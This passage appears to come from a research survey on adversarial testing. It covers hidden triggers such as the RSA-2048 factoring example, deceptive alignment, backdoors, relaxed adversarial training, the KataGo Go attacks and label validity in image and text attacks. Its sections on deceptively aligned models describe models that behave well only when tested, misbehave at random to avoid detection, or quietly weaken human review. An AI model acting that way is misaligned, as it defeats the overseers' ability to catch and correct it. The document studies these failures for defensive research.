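Multiplying two numbers is easy, so the model can check any proposed factors almost instantly. Finding the correct factors is so hard that the tester cannot write the one input that would make the model misbehave, and made-up factors fail the check. The model therefore passes every test. If somebody later factors the number and publishes the result, every copy of the model that reads it will misbehave.

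Hubinger extended the example in 2019 to any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. One of his triggers was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody in 2019 could show that such a proof existed, whereas a tester can show that RSA-2048 has factors.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof that settled a problem open for over 160 years. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step. No tester could have produced this proof as an input in 2019, but it is now public.

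RSA-2048 has still not been factored. Weis (2026) set the current public factoring record of 896 bits on 19 September 2026, also with Claude's help, as described in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that this was the second record in 16 days but the 2048-bit number remains out of reach for conventional computers. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

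The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. It estimates that factoring the number with the best known conventional method would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record factorization, of an 896-bit number. Computing power would have to double about 35 times to make that much work feasible, though a better method or a large quantum computer could make the factorization possible sooner.

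One proposed workaround is to let the adversary edit the model's internals so that the model acts as if it had seen the factors. This might work if the check sits in one recognisable place. But a model could run the same check in scrambled form, and working out whether two complicated circuits compute the same thing generally takes a lot of computation. Christiano's own suggestion is to have the adversary describe a dangerous situation instead of producing it.

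### Whether an absurd trigger matters

The RSA example proves that searching inputs can fail even when the tester understands the model completely. It does not show that any real model will contain such a trigger, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. If a meaningless string makes a chatbot produce gibberish, the failure is harmless. A nonsensical trigger matters when someone has planted it, or when the model has a reason to behave well only during testing.

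Researchers call the latter possibility deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. It could rely on something less exotic than RSA-2048. Hubinger suggests the date, since a model trained on web text from earlier years could misbehave once the year is 2030. A tester can type a false date but cannot supply the real news, software and prices of a future year.

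Researchers still disagree about how likely this is, and it is probably the weakest point in the case for concentrating on malign failures. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says in an interview with Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. If Shah is right, worst-case testing guards against something that may well not happen. It could still be worth doing where the harm would be irreversible, but how much effort to put into it would depend on the odds.

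Developers also have the whole record of a model's training, not just the finished model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares deceptive alignment with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a model. Scrambling could hide the mechanism from anyone who examines only the finished model. In deceptive alignment, however, no outsider chooses the trigger, so it has to arise from the model's design and training data. The training record may therefore be enough to reveal it.

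Some supposedly unfindable triggers are also less troublesome than they look. In a paper Filan quotes, Ziegler's group describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns the model's input into a number that begins with 80 zero bits. About one input in 10^24 would qualify, so even if a billion people each sent almost 3,000 prompts a day, the model would receive one about once in a billion years. This doesn't support the paper's claim that such inputs are too rare to find by brute force but common enough to turn up in a large deployment.

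With 50 zero bits, one such input would turn up in a typical year. But a tester who knew about the trigger could find one in a day or two by running SHA-256 on a graphics card, without using the model. A hash trigger that ordinary use is likely to set off therefore protects a model only from testers who have not discovered it. The RSA-2048 trigger also works against testers who know about it, because it depends on someone else eventually factoring the number.

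Testing every input would not catch every failure either. Ziegler points out that a deceptive model could wait for a clear sign that it has been deployed, or could misbehave at random and very rarely. In the random case, no particular input causes the misbehavior, so an adversary has no such input to find. For example, a model that misbehaves at random on one in 145 million inputs has a 99.3% chance of passing a million tests, and a 99.9% chance of misbehaving at least once in a billion uses.

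The strength of the whole case also depends on what happens after release. Testers cannot produce the factors of RSA-2048 in advance, but once the factors appear in a deployed model's input, an overseer can see them too. An overseer who reviews each action before it takes effect can stop a harmful one without having predicted the trigger. Ziegler's worry about cost applies here, since reviewing every action thoroughly may be too expensive. The review could also fail if the model had already weakened it through steps that each looked harmless. Ziegler says that weakening the review in this way would itself be unacceptable behaviour, and that overseers are responsible for noticing it.

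## Defining failure by unacceptable outputs

A perturbation budget limits the input so that the tester can keep using a copied label. The tester can instead leave the input free and limit what the system may do. If f(x) is the system's response to an input x, there are two ways to define failure:

| Kind of failure | The system fails on x if | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | f(x) differs from the correct label of x | The right answer for x |
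| Unacceptable output | f(x) falls in U(x), the set of unacceptable outputs for x | Which responses to x are intolerable |

A system passes under the output rule if, for every input x, its output f(x) is outside U(x), the set of unacceptable outputs for x. Counting wrong labels as failures is a special case in which U(x) contains every output except the right one. In practice, the output rule usually requires the tester to know much less than the right output. For example, a car can take a bend safely at many speeds, and a tester can tell that 90 miles an hour is unacceptable without knowing the ideal speed. If U(x) is the same for every input, the tester can judge an output without looking at the input.

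### Why turning a cat into a dog is no attack

An image classifier cannot have a fixed list of forbidden outputs, because every label is correct for some picture. An attacker with no limits could replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label from "cat" to "dog". According to Rando and colleagues, this is why image researchers settled on a norm to limit the attacker's changes. They needed some way to keep the content of the picture fixed.

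A rule such as "never give instructions for making a nerve agent" applies whatever the user types, so there is no need for a budget that limits how much an attacker can change the prompt. For this reason, researchers who attack language models almost always allow any input.

The same reasoning justifies letting the attacker change the model itself. Retraining a classifier until it gets everything wrong demonstrates nothing, but an attacker who retrains a chatbot and obtains the forbidden instructions has succeeded, even if the chatbot is now useless for anything else. Rando and colleagues point out that tests of language models therefore sometimes let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it.

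### Rules that still depend on the input

Few rules are completely independent of the input. Driving at 65 miles an hour is normal on a motorway and reckless on a residential street. "Yes, go ahead" is a fine reply to a colleague who wants to delete a folder of test files, but a terrible one if the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records. Naming the effect, as in "never approve the deletion of patient records", makes the rule sound universal, but a judge still has to see the input to tell whether "Yes, go ahead" broke it.

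Rando and colleagues describe an awkward case in which a user supplies harmful text and asks a chatbot to repeat it. If failure is defined by a list of forbidden texts and the chatbot complies, the attack counts as a success. Yet the user has learned nothing, and the test has revealed no new weakness. They conclude that no clear standard exists for which prompts count as valid attacks.

One fix would be to count only dangerous information that the output adds to the input. This makes U(x) depend on x again, but it suits a rule meant to keep knowledge from people who lack it. It would not suit a chatbot that posts to a company's public account, where repeating a slur from the input does as much damage as introducing one. The tester therefore has to specify which harm the rule should prevent before deciding whether repetition is a failure.

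A system can also satisfy most output rules by doing nothing. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request never writes anything forbidden. A test based on output rules therefore needs a separate measure of how useful the system is.

### The catastrophe oracle

Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, built that separation into a general model of training. An agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can ask an oracle, which might be a person or a program, whether a transcript is catastrophic. Once the agent is in use, a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The developer therefore judges a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

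Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if both of these conditions hold:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them.

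The plausibility condition brings back a limit on the input, though a judge rather than a norm sets it. Suppose a hacker feeds the car's cameras a perfect film of an empty motorway. No driver watching only the film could know about the pedestrian, so the oracle might excuse the car. A manufacturer that expects hackers to reach the cameras would want the oracle to count this as a failure. The choice of threat model affects what counts as failure, even when the rule is about outputs.

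The oracle can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including one that somebody made up, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. In use, the agent has to manage without the oracle. Christiano first describes an ideal way to prepare the agent for this. Before each real episode, the developer would:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
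2. If the oracle marks a transcript as catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and start again.
3. If every transcript is clean, let the agent act.

If the agent learns competently, this process is certain to end. The number of corrections is at most the time the agent needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The difficulty is the search in step 1. An agent that receives one of ten possible observations at each of 20 moments could face 10^20 different sequences. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

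Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game. A second agent, the adversary, plays the part of the environment. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary gets a reward of +1 and the first agent gets −1. Otherwise, the adversary gets −1. The first agent goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either, but Christiano doubts that this would work without other techniques.

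The model also assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A reader called this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only by results, some environment shows the car an injured pedestrian however it drives, so no policy is safe. Developers must therefore either limit the environment or have the oracle judge the agent's decision by what the agent could have known. Christiano's first condition suggests the second option, since it requires a bad decision.

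A person may be able to judge whether a weak system's output is unacceptable. But a powerful system could take an action that looks harmless to a human judge and leads to disaster. For such systems, Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a way to find out what the system knows about its own actions.

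### What makes a rule acceptable

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows Christiano in leaving open exactly which behaviour is acceptable. He instead adopts two conditions that any definition should meet:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
- Requiring a model always to behave acceptably does not make a hard task much harder.

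The definition of unacceptable behaviour has to forbid enough to prevent disasters and still leave the system free to do its job. A model could easily obey a ban on a list of words and still do terrible things. A ban on any action that might hurt someone would cover much more, but it would stop a surgical robot from performing surgery. Honest mistakes and failure to achieve anything of interest count as acceptable, because the average reward already penalises both. Hubinger's candidates for acceptable behaviour include not deceiving people and accepting correction from them.

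In an online discussion with Christiano, another researcher argued that no rule of this kind can capture everything people want. The proposed standard amounts to scoring a policy as follows:

score = average performance over inputs − worst catastrophe on any input

Both terms apply to one input at a time, but the value of an action may depend on what the system does elsewhere. Suppose two copies of a delivery robot have to meet at one of two doors, and either door would do. Neither choice is unacceptable, but the copies won't meet if one picks the front door and the other picks the back. Christiano replied that making a system predictable is a separate problem, like making it good at chess, and that safety methods only have to be compatible with the solution.

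That is a fair reply about the robots, but it does not address harm that a system spreads over several outputs, each harmless by itself. Applying the rule to whole transcripts helps if all the pieces fall within one transcript. The critic expected the problem to return even then, because a judge can only assess fairly short episodes.

Christiano hopes that a model can behave acceptably, by staying far away from anything irreversible, and still do its work almost as well. The critic doubted that this was possible when AI is used for something as large as preventing nuclear war, where nearly every decision involves avoiding catastrophe. The hope is more plausible for a system with a narrow job, such as answering questions about tax forms.

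### Relaxed adversarial training

An adversary in Christiano's game still has to produce the input that causes the failure, which is impossible if the trigger is the unknown factors of RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe such an input instead. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input and writes it as α. It works as a test that an input either meets or does not meet, such as "contains two factors of RSA-2048". One round of training runs as follows:

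1. The adversary studies the model, M, and offers a description α of inputs on which M might behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how likely M is to receive an input that fits α in use.
3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does receive one.
4. The training program multiplies the two estimates to get a penalty, and adjusts M to reduce it.
5. The adversary looks for a new description that makes the penalty as large as possible.

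In symbols, if x is an input that M receives in use and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x, the penalty is:

L(M) = the maximum over α of [ P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)) ]

Both probabilities are the overseer's estimates. Suppose the overseer expects one input in a million to contain the factors and thinks M would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is then 0.0000009, or 900 failures in a billion uses. Suppose it also expects one input in 10,000 to be in Latin verse and thinks M would misbehave on one in a million of those. That is one failure in ten billion uses, so the adversary does better by offering the factors. If training removes M's check for the factors and the overseer can see this, the overseer will lower the 90% estimate and the penalty will fall.

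In Christiano's earlier version, developers had to decide which descriptions the adversary could use. "An input that contains X" was allowed, but "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" was not, because no model could be guaranteed to behave well on inputs that fit it. Hubinger drops the restriction and relies on the overseer to give far-fetched descriptions a low probability.

The product for any α is the chance that an input both fits α and makes M misbehave, so it can't exceed the total chance of misbehaviour. A large product is therefore enough to reject a model, but a small one is reassuring only if the adversary searched well. The adversary could offer "any input on which M misbehaves", which makes the product equal to the total, but the overseer would then have to work out what those inputs are without the adversary's help.

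Most of the difficulty thus passes to the overseer. Hubinger would build it from the model itself, for example as a group of people who use copies of M along with tools for reading its internal workings. The scheme then needs four things to be true:

1. When the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour below some small threshold, the real chance is below it too. This requires a good picture of the inputs M will meet in use.
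2. For every model whose real chance is above the threshold, there is some description that would alert the overseer.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that behaves acceptably and that the overseer can confidently approve.

Hubinger expects the last of these to be the hardest. The overseer starts out unsure about every model, and any model, good or bad, fails if that doubt remains. Good behaviour in tests cannot remove the doubt when testers cannot produce the trigger for bad behaviour, so the overseer has to understand how the model works inside. If no competitive model can be made that transparent, Hubinger sees little chance for the scheme.

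Using the model to oversee itself creates another problem, because a model that has started to misbehave may also mislead the overseer. One remedy is to have an earlier, trusted version check the model. If that version can reliably judge models up to 100 training steps ahead, it could check the model 50 steps ahead, then 25 or 75, and so on until it finds where the unacceptable behaviour began. The developer would then restart training from just before that point.

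These ideas are an untested research agenda. Latent adversarial training, a related but more practical method, perturbs a model's internal activations instead of describing an input.

### Go, where the rules decide who won

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A program can do the oracle's main job here, because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Every position that legal moves can reach is a valid input, so there is no need to limit an attacker to a perturbation budget.

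Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During games, their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

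They trained this program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new adversary would lose every game against the full-strength program, so it started against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it began to win.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed a small corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Two human players would usually have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won.

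Wang and colleagues say they had switched off KataGo's features for playing by human conventions, which some people suspected were on, and that KataGo had been trained under these scoring rules at least as often as under any others. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it was configured to play by. But the trick would not have worked under the human convention, so even in Go, people have to choose the rules before they can decide what counts as failure.

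The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, exploited a weakness that does not depend on scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

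This adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

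A stronger player would also beat KataGo, so a loss alone isn't evidence of a defect. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Such a cycle shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing well. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) turned the idea into three standards. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute to train, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. Researchers can assess these standards indirectly, using the game results that the rules of Go determine.

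### Three defences in Go

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this kind of attack. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which was to start a small share of training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. For the second, the researchers trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

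| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
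| The same program | Ring, from an adversary outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was built for. The program from the nine-round contest beat all eight adversaries it had trained against. Yet an adversary from outside the contest, which took less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, though only 4% when it searched with 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. People find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the network that had learned to handle one version could still lose to another.

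The nine-round contest is close to the game that Christiano proposed, with a perfect judge of who won. By Christiano's rule, the final defender would not have passed, because the ninth adversary was still beating it. The middle rounds are more worrying, because a tester might have mistaken weak adversaries for progress. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did fairly poorly against the defender of the same round, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The researchers could use a good oracle to determine who won each game, but not whether the adversary had searched well enough.

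Finding attacks also used 18 times as much compute as defending against them over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed adversarial training as one possible way to reduce the compute needed. In Go, a pseudo-input might be "any position with a large ring of the defender's stones", which would cover many variations at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to make the search use less compute. Its method, MADRID, looks for situations in which agents play badly and doesn't require training an adversary.

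These results do not prove that every capable system has such a weakness. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and both teams found that extra search and training make attacks harder. Still, Go should be one of the easier domains in which to achieve robustness. The attacker has few options at each turn, failure is easy to detect, and the programs train entirely by playing against an opponent.

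### Output rules for language models

Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition for language model outputs, and that developers' policies rely on general phrases about not harming others. Early tests searched the response for particular phrases. Most testers now ask another language model to judge the response, but that model also makes errors. Many of these tests count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Refusals are easy to check for, but the tests are meant to detect harmful outputs.

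People can also disagree about the rule. If it forbids working instructions for a weapon, the tester needs an expert, because other readers often cannot tell whether the instructions would work. A non-expert can apply a rule against anything that looks like instructions, but the count of failures will then include nonsense that would help nobody.

One response is to pick a much narrower rule. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) used "avoid injuries" as a safe stand-in for avoiding a catastrophe. A language model generated continuations of a piece of text, a classifier filtered them, and people used special tools to search for failures in the classifier. Even a rule this narrow needs interpretation. If the original text already mentions a broken leg, the tester has to decide whether a continuation about the plaster cast violates the rule.

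Such a filter checks each output, so it can stop a forbidden one even if nobody predicted the input that caused it. But the filter is itself a classifier, and it fails when it mislabels text. An attacker who can influence what the model writes can look for forbidden text that the filter lets through. The tester then needs correct labels for the filter's inputs, which is the same problem the output rule was meant to avoid.

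Rules about actions can be easier to check. If an AI agent may pay only the accounts on an approved list, an ordinary program can compare each payment with the list. Schwinn and colleagues propose a test problem in which a model must keep a key secret, and a program can check this too by searching the output for the key. But neither rule comes close to satisfying Hubinger's first condition, because a model could follow both and still do a great deal of harm in other ways.

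## Finding the correct answer for an input nobody has labelled

A tester with no labelled starting input can ask a panel of people for the correct label, take it from the instructions that produced the new input, or apply a formal rule. Each method is sometimes wrong, and an adversary's search makes wrong labels much more common among the failures it reports.

Suppose a tester asks an image generator for 100,000 pictures of the digit 1, and 1% of them look like a 7 instead. The classifier under test mislabels 1% of the good pictures. The tester counts a picture as a failure whenever the classifier does not label it 1. The test then reports 990 real failures and about 1,000 badly drawn pictures that the classifier correctly labelled 7, so about half of the reported failures are false. A better classifier that mislabels only 0.1% of the good pictures would produce 99 real failures and still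 about 1,000 false ones. As the classifier improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of the reported failures.

### Instructions and rules

Song and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers that had guarantees against small changes. For each digit, they generated 1,000 pictures meant to show that digit but which the classifier labelled as something else. Five online workers then labelled each picture, and the majority vote decided its label. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made to fool one classifier and 88.8% of those made to fool the other, but for the digit 1 the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Worker error does not explain these low figures, since the majority vote was correct for 99.6% of ordinary digits.

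*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports a small check in which two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) as valid examples of the intended class. The share rose to 80% when the researchers kept the generator closer to its typical output. However, this restriction also narrows the search, which may then miss strange but readable digits.

A program that renders a three-dimensional model draws the object it was given, so the model's label correctly names the object in the image. But the image may not show enough to identify that object. For example, a person might not recognise a violin from a picture that shows it end-on.

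Formal rules give exact answers where the task has an exact definition, as in Go. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an artificial task of this kind, in which a network decides which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, a point lies on. The point's distance from the centre gives the correct answer. No such rule exists for photographs. If a program could tell a bird from a bicycle in every possible picture, the developer could simply use it as the classifier.

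### A unanimous panel

That leaves people, who sometimes disagree. Brown and colleagues deal with this by counting a failure only where a panel is unanimous. Let V be the set of inputs to which every member of the panel gives the same clear label, and let h(x) be that label. A model f fails on x if:

x is in V, f(x) ≠ h(x), and f(x) is not an abstention

Inputs outside V do not count for or against the model. Suppose there are two possible labels and five labellers, who each pick the wrong one 2% of the time. All five are right about a valid image with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the panel discards about 9.6% of valid images. All five are wrong with probability 0.02⁵. Looser voting rules discard fewer images but accept more wrong labels:

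| Rule for accepting a label | Valid images discarded | Valid images given a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 9.6% | 1 in 312 million |
| At least four agree | 0.4% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Majority | None | 1 in 13,000 |

The strict rule makes sense if a single failure is enough to defeat a model. When an image is discarded, the attacker only has to submit another, but if all the labellers make the same mistake, a model that gave the right answer would be counted as defeated. Discards matter more if the tester wants to report an attack success rate, because the discarded images may not be a random sample.

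The figures in the last column assume that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 2.5% of images are tricky, and that each labeller gets these wrong 80% of the time and always gets the rest right. The average error rate is still 2%. The panel now discards only 1.7% of valid images, so it looks more reliable than before, but it unanimously mislabels about one image in 120. An adversary who learns to find the tricky images will get a unanimous wrong label for a third of them.

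People who share a weakness tend to make the same mistakes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a method for running human studies of unrestricted attacks, requires volunteers to pass a colour blindness test first, because most of these attacks change colours. Its study asked 346 people whether images looked modified, and all six attacks were noticeable. A noticeable change doesn't necessarily change the correct label, since an obviously recoloured dog is still a dog.

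### Labels that change inside a budget

When a change within the perturbation budget alters what a picture shows, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong, but a test that reuses the original picture's label marks that answer as correct.

Jacobsen and colleagues first showed how much a picture can change without affecting a network's answer. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards. It turns a photo into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to calculate the probabilities of its 1,000 categories, and ignores the rest when classifying. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photo with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture. It looked like the second photo, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They also used a gradient search to produce the same kind of failure in a standard network.

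These changes had no size limit. Without a limit, an attacker can start from a dog and change the network's answer to "cat", or start from a cat and change the picture into a dog while the network still answers "cat". Both attacks can end at the same picture. With a limit, they reach different pictures, and the usual test looks only for the first kind.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that turn one MNIST digit into another while staying within the size limits that researchers use for attacks on these images. For each digit, their program searched the training images for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for changing the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the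 results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change to any pixel | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Goodfellow's comparison of digits had suggested that an image could change more before its correct label changed, because the closest pair he found differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel. But he compared only digits in the dataset, and people can read many others.

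One defence was proven to get at least 87% of test digits right under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the panel on only 63%. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with the panel on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the label copied from the original picture, even when people no longer accept that label for the changed one.

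Training against small changes made this problem worse. On pictures that had been changed within a budget of 0.3 and that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at that budget never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already found that classifiers trained against norm-bounded changes were more vulnerable to such attacks than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models could withstand large changes, so the effect may be much smaller at the budgets used for photographs.

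A better measure of distance would not, in general, make it safe to copy a picture's label to a nearby picture. Copying would be safe at every distance only if each picture were closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone with such a measure could store one picture of each digit and label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

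Some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. To identify them, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 images that their best model got wrong. They called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Removing them from the benchmark raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

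In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack was designed to mislead only the network, and a panel cannot detect this kind of shared error even when its members all agree. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the label is for. People who see a deer in an altered photo of a horse are right, as is the network, if the label should describe what the picture appears to show, but they are all wrong if it should record what was photographed. The study is too small to show how common such images are, and all three people belonged to the research team.

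### How long people look

People also need time to label images correctly. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in odd orientations, without backgrounds. Volunteers saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and then chose between two names. Later they saw the pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The last column below shows the result of the earlier calculation for the unusual poses, assuming independent errors.

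| Viewing time | Correct, upright | Correct, unusual pose | Unusual poses that five people would all get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 17% |
| 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 54% |
| No limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | 95% |

A panel that hurries would therefore throw out many of the poses on which networks fail, making the model look more robust than it is. Online workers paid a fixed sum per picture have a reason to hurry. Even the figure for unlimited time probably overstates how well people would label the pictures without being given options, because the volunteers chose between two names, one of which was correct.

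In the same experiment, a pose that fooled one image network tended to fool others but not people, unlike many of the CIFAR-10 images. Ollikka and colleagues chose the unusual poses using one network, EfficientNet, including some that it recognised and some that it did not. Five other image networks averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet recognised but only 54.2% on those it missed, while people did about equally well on both. How far a tester can trust a panel of people depends on the attack. For unusual poses, people are a much more independent check than another image network. Some models that handle both text and images come closer to people's accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, recognised 97.7% of the unusual poses.

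A newer result suggests that a model's confidence could help predict which pictures need a longer look. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed more than 300 people sets of three pictures, two of them of the same object from different angles, and asked for the odd one out. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, people scored 78.9 and the best model scored 83.0, not a significant difference. People were right 63.0% of the time on the sets where the model was least confident and 92.5% of the time where it was most confident. A tester could give low-confidence pictures to more labellers, or give the labellers more time. However, the task was to match shapes rather than name objects, and nobody chose the pictures to mislead that model.

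### Rewritten text

No edit to a text is small enough to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. An attacker who replaces "hilarious" with "horrible" in a film review reverses its verdict. Many automatic attacks pick substitutes that another program rates as similar, but that program often fails to detect such differences.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of these attacks on standard language tasks and asked five workers to label each surviving text. They kept a text only if at least four workers gave it the original label. For film reviews, the average attack success rate was 63.5% before filtering and 6.5% after.

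They conclude that around 90% of the attacks were invalid or ambiguous, but their own breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts before anyone read them, because the texts did not fool other models or had too many altered words. Neither problem shows that the correct answer had changed. Of the texts that workers read, 30–40% were rejected because the workers did not agree enough on a label, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a label that differed from the original. People therefore rejected between 50% and 70% of the texts they read.

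Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks that replace words. Readers gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, positive or negative, compared with 88.8% of unaltered reviews. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the shortfall from 100%, and ordinary disagreement for the other 11. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while for four others it was about the same as for unaltered text. If readers erred independently, requiring five of them to agree unanimously would discard about 45% of unaltered reviews, a far larger share than the same rule would discard of digits.

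Language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, but the rewrites may not keep the original meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two models rewrite 400 false claims to get them past automatic fact-checkers. One claim gave the wrong year for a film, 2010 instead of 2007. A rewrite corrected the year, the fact-checker stopped rejecting the claim, and this was counted as a successful attack under the usual scoring. In the most extreme case, with instructions to drop or weaken details, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 0.27% when only rewrites that kept the false claim were counted.

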